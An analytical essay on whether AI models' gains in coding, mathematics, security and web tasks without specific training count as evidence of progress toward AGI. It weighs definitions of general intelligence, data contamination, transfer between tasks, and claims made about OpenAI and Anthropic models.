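# Do gains in coding, reasoning and web navigation without specific training show progress toward AGI?

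## What the claim says and the terms it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with broad, human-level cognitive ability. Many people argue that developers are getting closer to it because general-purpose models have become much better at programming, reasoning and using websites without specific training in those tasks. The best-known case is the language model Claude Mythos Preview. Its developer, Anthropic, said in April 2026 that the model's skill at computer security emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

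Skills that a system was not specifically trained for attract this much attention because they seem to show the generality that AGI, artificial general intelligence, is named for. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) recount in *Position* that Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in a 1997 article on military technology, and that Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel made it popular among computer scientists from 2001. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces that popularity to frustration with projects such as Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion but could do little else.

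Written out as an inference, the claim has five steps:

1. A model improved in some domain, D.
2. The model had no specific training in D, meaning no data, tasks or rewards chosen to improve that very skill.
3. So the gain is transfer: training on other kinds of task caused it.
4. AGI requires transfer of this kind.
5. So the gain is evidence of progress toward AGI.

Critics can accept most of this and still reject the conclusion. Some doubt that the model improved at all, because a score can rise through contamination, which means that test problems or close copies of them were in the training data. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model solved more than a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, but that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to the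 test data while developing o3. Critics also dispute what developers put into training, and therefore whether D was absent from it.

Even if D was absent, the gain may not be transfer. A better harness (the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions during a test) or more computing time per question can also raise a score, and experiments have to settle whether training in one domain improves others at all. Two further disputes bear on the premise that AGI requires this kind of transfer. One is whether abilities rise together across models, as they should if something general is improving. The other is whether current systems can learn unfamiliar tasks or only do well on tasks similar to those they were trained on.

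### How developers train a model

The meaning of "without specific training" depends on how models are trained. Developers train current models in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the correct continuation more likely. Developers don't have to pick out individual skills at this stage, because the model learns them from predicting the text. Google pretrained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, on a dataset of 780 billion tokens. Half of it was social media conversation, 27% filtered web pages, 13% books, 5% source code, 4% Wikipedia and 1% news. For Mythos Preview, only the broad categories of data are known. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's documentation, lists public internet data, public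 and private datasets, and synthetic data.

Later stages of training target more specific skills. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a task many times and an automatic check accepts or rejects each attempt. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the accepted ones more likely. This method suits programming and mathematics because software tests or known answers can serve as the check. For tasks that take many actions, developers build training environments, which are simulated workplaces, websites or programs where the model can practise. For web navigation, the environment might be an imitation online shop where the model is told to order a certain pair of shoes and a script then checks the shop's database to see whether the order is right.

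D can enter training in several ways. The pretraining data may include text about D that nobody added on purpose. A developer may set tasks in D and reward success. Or a developer may set tasks in a neighbouring domain that happen to exercise the same skill. This last case is the hardest to classify.

### Three readings of "without specific training"

People use the phrase in at least three senses:

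- No data: the training material contained nothing about D.
- No practice: the material may have contained text about D, but developers set no tasks and gave no rewards aimed at D.
- No intention: developers did not set out to improve D, whatever the material and the tasks happened to contain.

Only the no-data sense comes close to establishing transfer without further argument. In the no-intention sense, a gain in D might be ordinary learning from material about D that nobody noticed. People also confuse the senses when they repeat claims. For example, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news item, reported Anthropic's remark about where its model's security skill came from as a flat statement that the company had not trained the model on security-related tasks.

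PaLM's ability to translate fits the no-intention reading of "without specific training" but not the no-data reading. It translated surprisingly well although its developers had not deliberately included the paired sentences from which ordinary translation systems learn. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, looked for such pairs in its training data. They used a language tagger to find passages that mixed English with one of 44 other languages, split those passages into sentences, and used a second model to match sentences with the same meaning. About 1.4% of the training passages were bilingual and 0.34% contained at least one translated pair. This came to more than 30 million pairs, with thousands for even the rarest of the 44 languages. The data also contained the format researchers usually use to test translation, in which each sentence follows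 the English name of its language and a colon.

To test whether the accidental pairs mattered, Briakou and colleagues removed the ones they had detected and trained smaller versions of PaLM without them. At one billion parameters, translation into English from the best-represented languages fell by 7.4 points on BLEU, a 0–100 measure of overlap with a human translation, when the prompt contained no worked examples, and by 5.9 points when it contained five. At eight billion parameters the loss was smaller, around 2 to 3 points in several conditions. I think this shows that a good part of what looked like untrained skill in the small models was trained, but that the larger model depended less on the pairs. Some of the remaining skill may be transfer from text in each language separately, and some may come from pairs that the search missed, since it covered only whole sentences and only translation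 to and from English.

### How far a skill carries

Transfer ranges from near, as when practice in one programming language improves work in another, to far, as when practice in programming improves the analysis of a legal contract. The less two tasks share, the farther the transfer. There is no agreed way to measure this distance, and much of the disagreement over particular cases is about how far apart the tasks are. For example, searching for a security flaw in a program can look like a new domain or like ordinary debugging with a different aim. Farther transfer gives the claim about AGI more support, because any system that learns at all would be expected to show near transfer.

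Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, offers a scale for the systems themselves. At the bottom he puts programs that do not generalise, such as one that plays tic-tac-toe by working through every possible game. Above them come three degrees:

- Local generalisation, or robustness, is the handling of new cases from a known distribution, given plenty of examples. An image classifier that tells unseen cats from unseen dogs has it.
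- Broad generalisation, or flexibility, covers a wide category of related tasks without further human help, including situations the system's creators could not have foreseen. Chollet's examples are a fully self-driving car and a robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.
- Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with anything met before. In 2019 Chollet knew of no example outside biology.

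He also distinguishes two kinds of generalisation by who has not met the task before, and this distinction matters more here than the scale. System-centric generalisation is success on situations new to the system, while developer-aware generalisation is success on situations new to both the system and its developers. Suppose a developer expects testers to ask models to book flights on unfamiliar websites, and builds a hundred imitation booking sites for its model to practise on. Success on the test site would be system-centric generalisation, because the model has not met that site. But it would be little evidence of developer-aware generalisation, because the developer anticipated that kind of task and prepared the model for it.

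The worry is old. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Evans could study the puzzles in advance and write the solution into the program, and Chollet argues that in such cases the developers, rather than the machine, have solved the test. Modern developers write training environments instead of rules, and it is fair to ask how much that changes. A model trained in such environments does learn something, and it may be able to use what it learned outside them, but we can't tell how far this extends from its score on a task the developers foresaw.

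### Four families of definition

Whether AGI requires transfer depends on how people define AGI. Most definitions used in debates about gains without specific training fall into four families.

The oldest of the four is about achieving goals. After collecting some 70 definitions of intelligence, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version has an agent and an environment take turns: the agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. Writing π for the agent and μ for an environment, the agent's intelligence is

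Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments with bounded total reward, V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the environment's complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that produces it. Simple environments therefore weigh most. Nobody can compute this sum for a real system, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) concedes that the definition is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

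The formula itself takes no account of training history. A gain in D raises the total whether or not the model practised D, but only by D's share, so the argument needs gains in many domains. The reasoning that led Legg and Hutter to the formula gives less weight to skill a model already has. They call the ability to solve a hard problem at once "a matter of experience, rather than intelligence", and judge intelligence by how quickly an agent adapts. In their toy example, an agent repeatedly guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. It should always guess one if the coins are fair, but an intelligent agent will notice after some rounds if they are biased and change its guess.

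A second family of definitions describes AGI by the work it can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, AGI does not require far transfer, because a company could build it by training a model on every occupation, one after another. Gains without specific training would still make AGI cheaper to build, since occupations are numerous and training for each is expensive, but the definition does not require them. Morris and colleagues object that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no well-defined economic value. OpenAI has since used the term more loosely. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps AGI as the company's mission but does not define it.

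Morris, Legg and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose several levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. "Emerging" means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at least the 90th, and "Exceptional" at least the 99th. "Superhuman" means better than everyone. They separately classify systems as narrow or general. A general system must reach a level on most cognitive tasks to earn it, so an outstanding result in one domain does not raise its rating.

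This family falls between the others on the role of training. Morris and colleagues want to judge capabilities and not the processes behind them, which suggests that the source of a skill does not matter. Yet they also treat the ability to learn new skills as essential to generality, reasoning that nobody can optimise a system in advance for every possible use. A gain without specific training is indirect evidence of that ability, because a model that finishes training with an unexpected skill has not shown that it can learn another on demand.

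The framework does not specify which tasks belong in the test or what share of them a system must pass. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that the framework treats generality as all or nothing. They propose five degrees instead, based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered. That would suit the present argument better, since a gain in one more domain could then count as a step. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the framework for treating generality explicitly but notes that the choice and revision of benchmarks remain tied to the laboratory that wrote it. More recent work tries to specify the tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten abilities, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a taxonomy of human cognition, arguing that existing tests miss much of its breadth.

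Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. He measures it by how much skill a system gains over a range of tasks, relative to the knowledge its makers built in, the experience it consumed and the difficulty of the generalisation involved. Skill by itself shows little, since a developer with unlimited data or built-in knowledge can give a system as much of it as desired. He concludes that high skill at a single task, such as chess, demonstrates intelligence in a person, who had to use general ability to acquire it, but not in a machine that may have reached it some other way.

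This definition most clearly makes transfer a requirement for AGI, and it also sets the hardest conditions. Neither the model nor its developers can have prepared specifically for the task, and the calculation has to include all the model's other training. A model that gains a little in D after training on millions of tasks elsewhere may have generalised, but not efficiently. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, makes the same complaint in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), saying that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole internet. Chollet's definition also led to a series of puzzle tests, the latest of which is ARC-AGI-3.

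### Progress and arrival

A gain can be evidence of progress toward AGI without coming close to proving that AGI has arrived. It supports the view that general ability is growing if it is more likely on that view than on the rival view that developers trained on close relatives of D. Suppose, for illustration, that the gain has a probability of 0.9 if general ability grew and 0.3 if it did not. Seeing the gain then triples the odds that general ability grew. If the developers trained the model on near copies of D, the gain was equally likely either way, so even a high score leaves the odds unchanged. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on the training record, and a small gain in a domain far from the training data can be stronger evidence than a large gain in one close to it.

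Reaching AGI means crossing a threshold, and it is easier to show that a system has not crossed it than that it has. According to Morris and colleagues, finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot is enough to show that it is not AGI at a given level. Showing that it is AGI would require success on most of a broad benchmark, including new tasks that testers keep adding. No single gain made without specific training could show this. Likewise, a critic who finds a simple task that a model fails can argue that it has not reached AGI, but does not yet have an argument against progress toward it.

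People have linked the two claims since at least 2023. That year Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig declared that AGI was already here, partly because, as Musser reports, language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Morris and colleagues rated the same generation of models "Emerging AGI", the lowest level, because they did not think wide range was enough without reliable performance. In September 2026 OpenAI suggested that AGI might have arrived, or be imminent, with its model Astra. Goertzel, who uses Astra, told Musser that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it still lacks a creative spark.

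Some researchers reject the idea of general intelligence, and if they are right, there can be no progress toward AGI. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," the psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American. In her view, different problems call for different abilities, and strength in one can come with weakness in another. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly, and for related reasons plan badly. If machines are like that, a gain in coding need not bring gains elsewhere, and might even make a system worse at something else.

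## The case that untrained gains are evidence of general intelligence

Some researchers think AI systems already have general intelligence, and they base much of their argument on how the systems perform on tasks they weren't trained for. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made the best-known version of this argument in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023). They wrote that the leading language models of the time "perform competently even on novel tasks they were not trained for", which no earlier kind of AI could do.

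Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's argument depends largely on how they distinguish narrow from general systems. A narrow system does one task, or a fixed set of tasks, and engineers train it on each. Adding tasks to the set doesn't make the system general, they argue, because it still does only what its engineers envisioned. A general system can also do tasks that its designers never thought of. This is close to Chollet's developer-aware generalisation, except that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig don't limit how much training the system may receive beforehand.

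They call the models general in five respects: topics, tasks, kinds of data, languages, and what the essay calls instructability. Instructability is the most important to the argument. An instructable model can pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt or from a description alone, which researchers call in-context learning. One of their examples is a request for "equiantonyms", which they define as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. "Warm" and "cool" are one such pair. The training text is unlikely to contain lists of equiantonyms, so the model has to apply the definition given in the prompt.

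Their evidence from translation is weaker. They wrote that large models could translate even between languages with no paired examples in the training data. But Briakou and colleagues' work on PaLM showed that such examples can enter the data unnoticed, so a claim like this needs to be supported by a search of the training data.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also give reasons to distrust some of the evidence for their own view. A person who passes a law exam can usually handle a range of related questions, but a model may not, because developers often tune models to the exact types of question on the test. A skill that seems to emerge suddenly may also have been growing all along, and the apparent jump may come from how the test is scored. On a test of only five-digit arithmetic, small models get every problem wrong, while models above a certain size get most of them right. If the test also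 includes easier problems and gives credit for each correct digit, scores rise smoothly with size. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig credit this point to Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo.

They reject any requirement that an AGI be built in a particular way. They argue that if a system passes a well-made test, its construction doesn't matter, and if that seems wrong, the test needs changing. But training history still matters to the choice of test. A well-made test, as they describe it, includes questions the system could not have memorised, and testers can only write such questions if they know roughly what the system trained on.

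One objection to saying that nobody trained the models for these tasks is that language models, like chess programs, are trained on one specific task, predicting the next word. Agüera y Arcas's answer, which he gave to Musser in September 2026, is that language is an "AGI-complete" task. The term borrows from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if anyone who can solve it can also solve every other problem in the class. Predicting the next word in all kinds of text takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar. For example, a model needs some chemistry to continue a worked chemistry problem correctly. In people, language is a separate faculty, and someone who loses it through brain damage may still play chess or do mathematics. Agüera y Arcas thinks language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning, so a model that masters language gains a much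 broader capacity.

He also treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. If language models were general from the start, then AGI already exists, and a new model's unexpected skill in programming or security raises its level of ability rather than bringing AGI closer. That skill could still support his view of what language training produces.

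### The evidence people accept in one another

In a February 2026 comment in Nature, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to machine learning, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, they define general intelligence as strong performance (depth) in several domains (breadth), such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. By this definition, a system need not be perfect or master everything, since no person meets that standard, and it need not work like a human brain. "Insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too," Chen says.

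Chen and colleagues propose three tiers of evidence. The lowest is roughly the Turing test, and requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. Other researchers at their university found in March 2025 that judges in such a test took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The expert tier requires gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several domains, and competent creative and practical reasoning. Chen and colleagues think the leading language models meet both tiers. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, and they point out that few people meet it either.

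In a passage quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues say they think intelligence should be inferred from performance in machines, as it already is in people. Nobody looks inside other people's heads to verify that they understand. People infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving. Chen and colleagues accept that no single test is definitive, but say that evidence accumulates.

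Untrained gains support this argument because they count against the rival explanation that language models only recombine patterns from their training text and must fail on new problems. Chen and colleagues do not think it matters how much text a model needed beforehand. They write that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery is as good a player as one who took a year. By Chollet's definition, however, the faster learner is more intelligent. This part of the disagreement is about how to define intelligence, which no experiment will settle.

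Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus have since replied to the comment, and philosophers raised objections under the Daily Nous post as soon as it appeared. Tim Maudlin argued there that an inference from behaviour should use everything known about how the behaviour was produced. A look-up table with a stored reply to every possible message could hold a conversation without any intelligence. When a person answers well, the listener also knows that a human brain produced the answer without help from a phone, and Maudlin thinks the listener is right to consider this.

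The look-up table shows why the argument from consistency depends on facts about training. An examiner can safely assume that a student has not read the answers to every past paper in the world, but someone has to check what a language model was trained on. The look-up table doesn't show that language models lack intelligence, though Maudlin believes they lack it.

### Skills that different tasks share

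The usual explanation for why a model improves at something nobody trained it to do is that tasks which look different draw on the same smaller skills. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI describes how reinforcement learning taught its model o1 to correct its own errors, break complex tasks into manageable parts and try another approach when one fails. OpenAI also trained o1 to use tools, especially to write and run code. Most of these skills aren't specific to any subject. In the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain quote Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who similarly wrote that models trained on a wide range of automatically checked tasks "spontaneously" develop strategies that look like reasoning.

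Suppose someone asks a model to book the cheapest refundable ticket for a train that reaches a certain city before noon on Friday. The model splits the job into finding trains that arrive in time, comparing fares, checking the refund rules and booking. It uses the site's search form to look up trains. The cheapest fare looks refundable, but the model checks the fare conditions, finds that it isn't, and moves to the next fare. On the payment page, it notices that the date now reads Saturday because the site reset the form when the fare changed. It goes back and corrects the date.

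Now suppose that a shop's sales program reports the wrong total for some months, and the model has to find out why. It separates the program into the parts that read the records, pick out one month's sales and add them up. It runs the program on a whole year and sees that only the months with 31 days are wrong. Perhaps the program stops counting at day 30. To test this, the model writes a small file with a single sale on 31 March and runs the program again. The total is zero, so the guess was right. It changes the limit to 31, reruns everything, and notices that the March total is now slightly too high because the program is also counting the test file, so it deletes the file.

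The two tasks have little subject matter in common. But debugging alone would give a model practice in testing a guess before relying on it and checking whether its last step had worked, and it could do both on the ticket site. Mathematicians do something similar when they try a conjecture on small cases, as do security researchers when they guess how a program will handle a strange input and then try it. Anthropic explains Mythos Preview's security skill in a similar way.

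If tasks improve together because they share skills, they are more alike than they look, and the transfer between them is weaker evidence of general intelligence. To support a claim about general intelligence, the shared skills have to be ones that most cognitive work needs. Noticing errors is a good candidate, but running a program and reading its output is a poor one. Even noticing errors can depend on knowledge of the subject. A model can spot a wrong date on a ticket by comparing it with the request, but it can't spot an unenforceable clause in a contract without knowing some law.

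Some heavy users of these models report a pattern that fits this worry. *AGI is Here*, a forum post of February 2026, claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 were "minimum viable AGI" because they could reason, plan, pursue goals and make a meaningful attempt at most tasks. One reader replied that an older model, Opus 4, had seemed very good at monitoring its own work while programming but became confused on tasks just outside programming, where it lacked the other skills that make self-monitoring useful. The reader thought Opus 4.6 was probably somewhat better at this overall, but would bet against it being good enough outside code and mathematics. Both the post and the reply are impressions, unsupported by measurements.

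### General models against specialised ones

If general skills matter more than specialised preparation, general models should sometimes outperform systems built for a single purpose. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* gives a detailed example, comparing two of the company's systems on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students.

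OpenAI built the specialised system, o1-ioi, by giving o1 more reinforcement learning on hard programming problems and adding a strategy that people had designed for the contest. The system divided each problem into its separately scored subtasks and wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask. It then ran the candidates on test inputs it had generated, grouped programs with matching outputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants.

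The general system, o3, was a later model with more reinforcement learning and no strategy designed for the contest. OpenAI sampled 1,024 solutions per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. The table below gives OpenAI's results, with ratings from CodeForces, a website that hosts programming contests. The maximum score at the olympiad was 600, and a gold medal required about 360.

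| System | CodeForces rating | IOI 2024, 50 submissions per problem | IOI 2024, 10,000 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | – | – |
| o1-ioi | 2214 | 213 | 362.14 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 | – |

The hand-built strategy raised o1-ioi's score to 213, from the average of 156 it would have got if OpenAI had picked its 50 submissions at random. But o3 scored far higher without that strategy, and had developed its own way of checking programs, which was simpler than the system o1-ioi's designers had built by hand. When o3 could not easily verify a fast program, it often wrote a slow, simple one for the same problem and compared the outputs.

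This is good evidence that general training can replace strategies designed by people, but much weaker evidence of skill without specific training. OpenAI had already trained o1 to write and run code, and it gives no figure for how much of o3's extra training was programming. It also trained o3 with far more computing power. o3 attempted the olympiad problems after the competition and with newer training data, although OpenAI searched that data and reports that the problems were not in it. All the results come from OpenAI.

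OpenAI also tested whether the improvement extended beyond contest puzzles. It reports that o3 improved on o1 by 22.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. These problems are more realistic than the puzzles, but both involve programming, so any transfer was between closely related tasks.

Specialised methods remain useful. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad with gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download. They generated many solutions, grouped them by behaviour and ranked the groups, much as o1-ioi did. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a complete pipeline for training a model in competitive programming. The training raised the model's scores on the same olympiad, and refining solutions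 over repeated attempts took it to gold with 50 submissions. So a new general model can beat the previous generation's specialist even though specialisation still improves a given model.

Mathematics offers a similar comparison. In 2024 Google DeepMind's specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. They combined a language model with elements of classic search algorithms (The Decoder, 2025). In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of that year's six and scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for gold. The model had two sessions of four and a half hours, with no internet or tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

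OpenAI presented this as a result about general ability. Alexander Wei, one of the researchers, said in a statement reproduced on Simon Willison's blog that the team had avoided "narrow, task-specific methodology". He credited advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning and in using computing power while the model answers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the result "part of our main push towards general intelligence", according to Redwood Research's blog.

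Most of what is known about the result comes from OpenAI. Three former medallists graded the proofs, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and nobody had independently confirmed the score when the company announced it. The gold medal was also a deliberate goal. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, which introduces an interview with the team, describes three people sprinting toward it for two months. The Decoder reports OpenAI's claim that it did not train the model specifically on olympiad tasks, but the model may still have trained on a great deal of other mathematics. The result is better evidence that one training method works in many domains than that mathematical skill came without mathematical training.

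In the best-documented case from 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In 1946, Erdős studied how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed on a plane. He found that a carefully spaced grid does slightly better than a simple one, and conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. The model found an infinite family of arrangements whose advantage grows as a power of the number of points. OpenAI says this was a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem.

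Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it, but the description of the model's training rests on OpenAI's word. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* also describes a model trained for general reasoning, and Science News' *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails* adds that it used no mathematical software. But a model trained for general reasoning may still have practised a lot of mathematics. The proof was also one success in a broader testing effort, and a success rate would be better evidence of how general the ability is.

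Science News describes the proof as a product of perseverance rather than creative insight. This is roughly what the shared-skills explanation predicts, since a model that keeps detecting its own errors can keep trying new approaches for a long time. Someone sceptical of AGI may still see the reliance on perseverance as a weakness.

### Widening the range of practice

If practice in a few domains produces skills that carry over to others, practice in thousands might produce a model that adapts to almost anything. Mechanize's July 2025 essay *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* makes this prediction by analogy with pretraining. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in the prompt, whereas developers had usually adapted earlier models to one task at a time. Mechanize thinks reinforcement learning (RL) is still at that earlier stage, with developers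 training models on only a few environments. It expects developers to move to thousands of varied environments, and it expects the resulting models to have "task-agnostic abilities" and adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

The program AlphaGo Zero shows why the variety of training might matter more than the amount. It used more computing power in training than GPT-3 did, but it was trained only on Go and could play nothing else.

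Mechanize argues that developers could raise spending on reinforcement learning to the level of pretraining without greatly increasing their overall costs, but that they lack enough environments with tasks a program can score. It proposes replication training, in which a model practises by reproducing existing software and automatic tests check the copy. Barber and Denain cite a report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year.

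Mechanize has a commercial interest in this prediction because it sells such environments. It describes its business as developing virtual work environments, benchmarks and training data, with the aim of automating the whole economy.

The analogy with pretraining is also incomplete, because the text for pretraining already existed and covered nearly everything people write about, while someone has to build the environments for RL. Automatic scoring is also much easier for programming than for tasks such as negotiation or teaching. In a forum thread about *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025), one reader doubted that even comprehensive software test suites would give a model skill at entirely new tasks. To show that they do, developers would need to test models on kinds of tasks left out of training, and fewer of these remain with each environment they add.

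### Brockman's claim about Astra

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has long bet on general-purpose language models. In spring 2026 he told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the debate about how far text models could go now had a clear answer: "it is going to go to AGI". But he did not think AGI had been reached, and R&D World quotes his estimate as "basically 70 to 80% there". He expected AGI to be jagged, very capable at some tasks and much less so at others, but with a minimum level of competence at almost any intellectual task people do on a computer.

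Brockman went further on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, quotes him as saying "I think we're there." Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* gives a fuller and more tentative quotation, in which he imagined people looking back in a couple of years and asking when AGI was created. He thought the answer would be about this time and might be this model.

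Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that OpenAI did not make this claim formally in its launch materials. It is also unclear which definition of AGI Brockman had in mind. Business Standard cites the charter's definition, which concerns economically valuable work, while Constantin reports that OpenAI defines AGI as systems generally smarter than humans. Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" only days earlier, according to the Hindustan Times.

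In Fried's account of the briefing, Brockman calls Astra a "generational leap" but does not claim that its skills arose without specific training. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, does report a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a test built around unfamiliar tasks. But it attributes Astra's improvement in professional work partly to "targeted training for professional environments".

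## The case that such gains fall short of general intelligence

Few critics of the AGI claim deny that language models have improved. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their reply to Chen and colleagues, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accept that the models score well on benchmarks, write fluently about many subjects and have sometimes solved open problems in mathematics, but they deny that this amounts to general intelligence. Other sceptics point to the kinds of task on which models have improved, the way developers train them, or the abilities they still lack. Still others accept that the models have general abilities but doubt that AGI is a threshold anyone could see a model cross.

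### Good scores and general intelligence

Quattrociocchi and colleagues say researchers introduced the term AGI for systems that cope with a wide range of environments and apply what they know to new situations. Later writers, they say, weakened it until it meant high scores on many benchmarks or the ability to do a large share of paid work. They think Chen and colleagues' argument depends on this weaker meaning.

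Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite, supports part of their argument because it requires success in far more environments than any set of benchmarks contains. But Legg and Hutter's formula scores an agent only by the rewards it obtains, not by how it works inside. It therefore doesn't support another of Quattrociocchi and colleagues' demands, that evidence of intelligence should include the process behind the behaviour.

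They defend that demand with an experiment on pigeons. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and the birds could then sort photographs they had never seen. Few would conclude that pigeons can reason flexibly about people. In a more recent example, Loru and colleagues (2025) compared how people and language models rated the reliability of the same news sources. The two often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings even if the prompt pointed out the uncertainty.

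The process matters because it affects results in untested cases. An editor who replaced human raters with a model might notice no difference on well-known newspapers, but a large one on a new site that mixes real reports with invented ones. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite Gu and colleagues (2025), who found that models stayed accurate on medical tests when key inputs were missing but became unstable after minor changes. If a model answers correctly without the evidence its answer should depend on, it must be getting the answer some other way, perhaps from patterns in how people write such questions.

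This is a good objection to anyone who infers general intelligence from scores on familiar tests. It is weaker against gains without specific training, because those are successes outside the cases that developers trained and tested for. Quattrociocchi and colleagues can answer that few domains really fall outside those cases, because developers increasingly train on benchmarks or on synthetic data that closely resembles them.

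The economic evidence from Quattrociocchi and colleagues is less persuasive. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity, a measure of how much an economy produces from given labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is a projection, and it depends on how firms use AI as well as on what AI can do. They also say that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns from AI, but a firm can get a poor return from a capable system by using it badly.

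Chen and colleagues have answered objections of this general kind. In a comment excerpted on the web page *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), they criticise hypotheses that are revised after each success so that they always predict failure just beyond what models can now do. They call this "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

The complaint is fair against a sceptic who never names a test. According to R&D World, Marcus told an audience at the Royal Society that systems taken out of the kinds of things they were trained on "can often have problems". Almost any result is compatible with that claim. A testable version would specify a domain, a success rate and a training history. The objection about process is easier to test because, if it is right, models that agree with people on ordinary cases will differ from them when evidence is missing or conflicting.

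### Work that a program can check

Programming, computer security, mathematics and many web tasks all involve digital, mostly symbolic work, and a program can often check within seconds whether an attempt succeeded. Because the fields are similar in these ways, a model that improves in all four may have shown less breadth than it seems to have.

Developers have a reason to concentrate on fields where answers can be checked automatically, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards depends on such checks. In December 2025, Karpathy described the method's rise in a passage on Willison's blog, giving mathematics and code puzzles as examples of environments. Testers also prefer tasks that they can score easily. Because these fields are the easiest to train on and measure, published results would show gains across several of them even if models had improved at nothing else.

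The skills that these tasks share may also depend on quick feedback. A model looking for a bug can try fifty changes in an hour and keep the one that works. A company deciding where to build a warehouse chooses once and may not know for years whether it chose well. It may never know, because fuel prices and customers will also have changed by then. The company has to judge its options before it sees any results, and practice at debugging may do little to develop that judgement.

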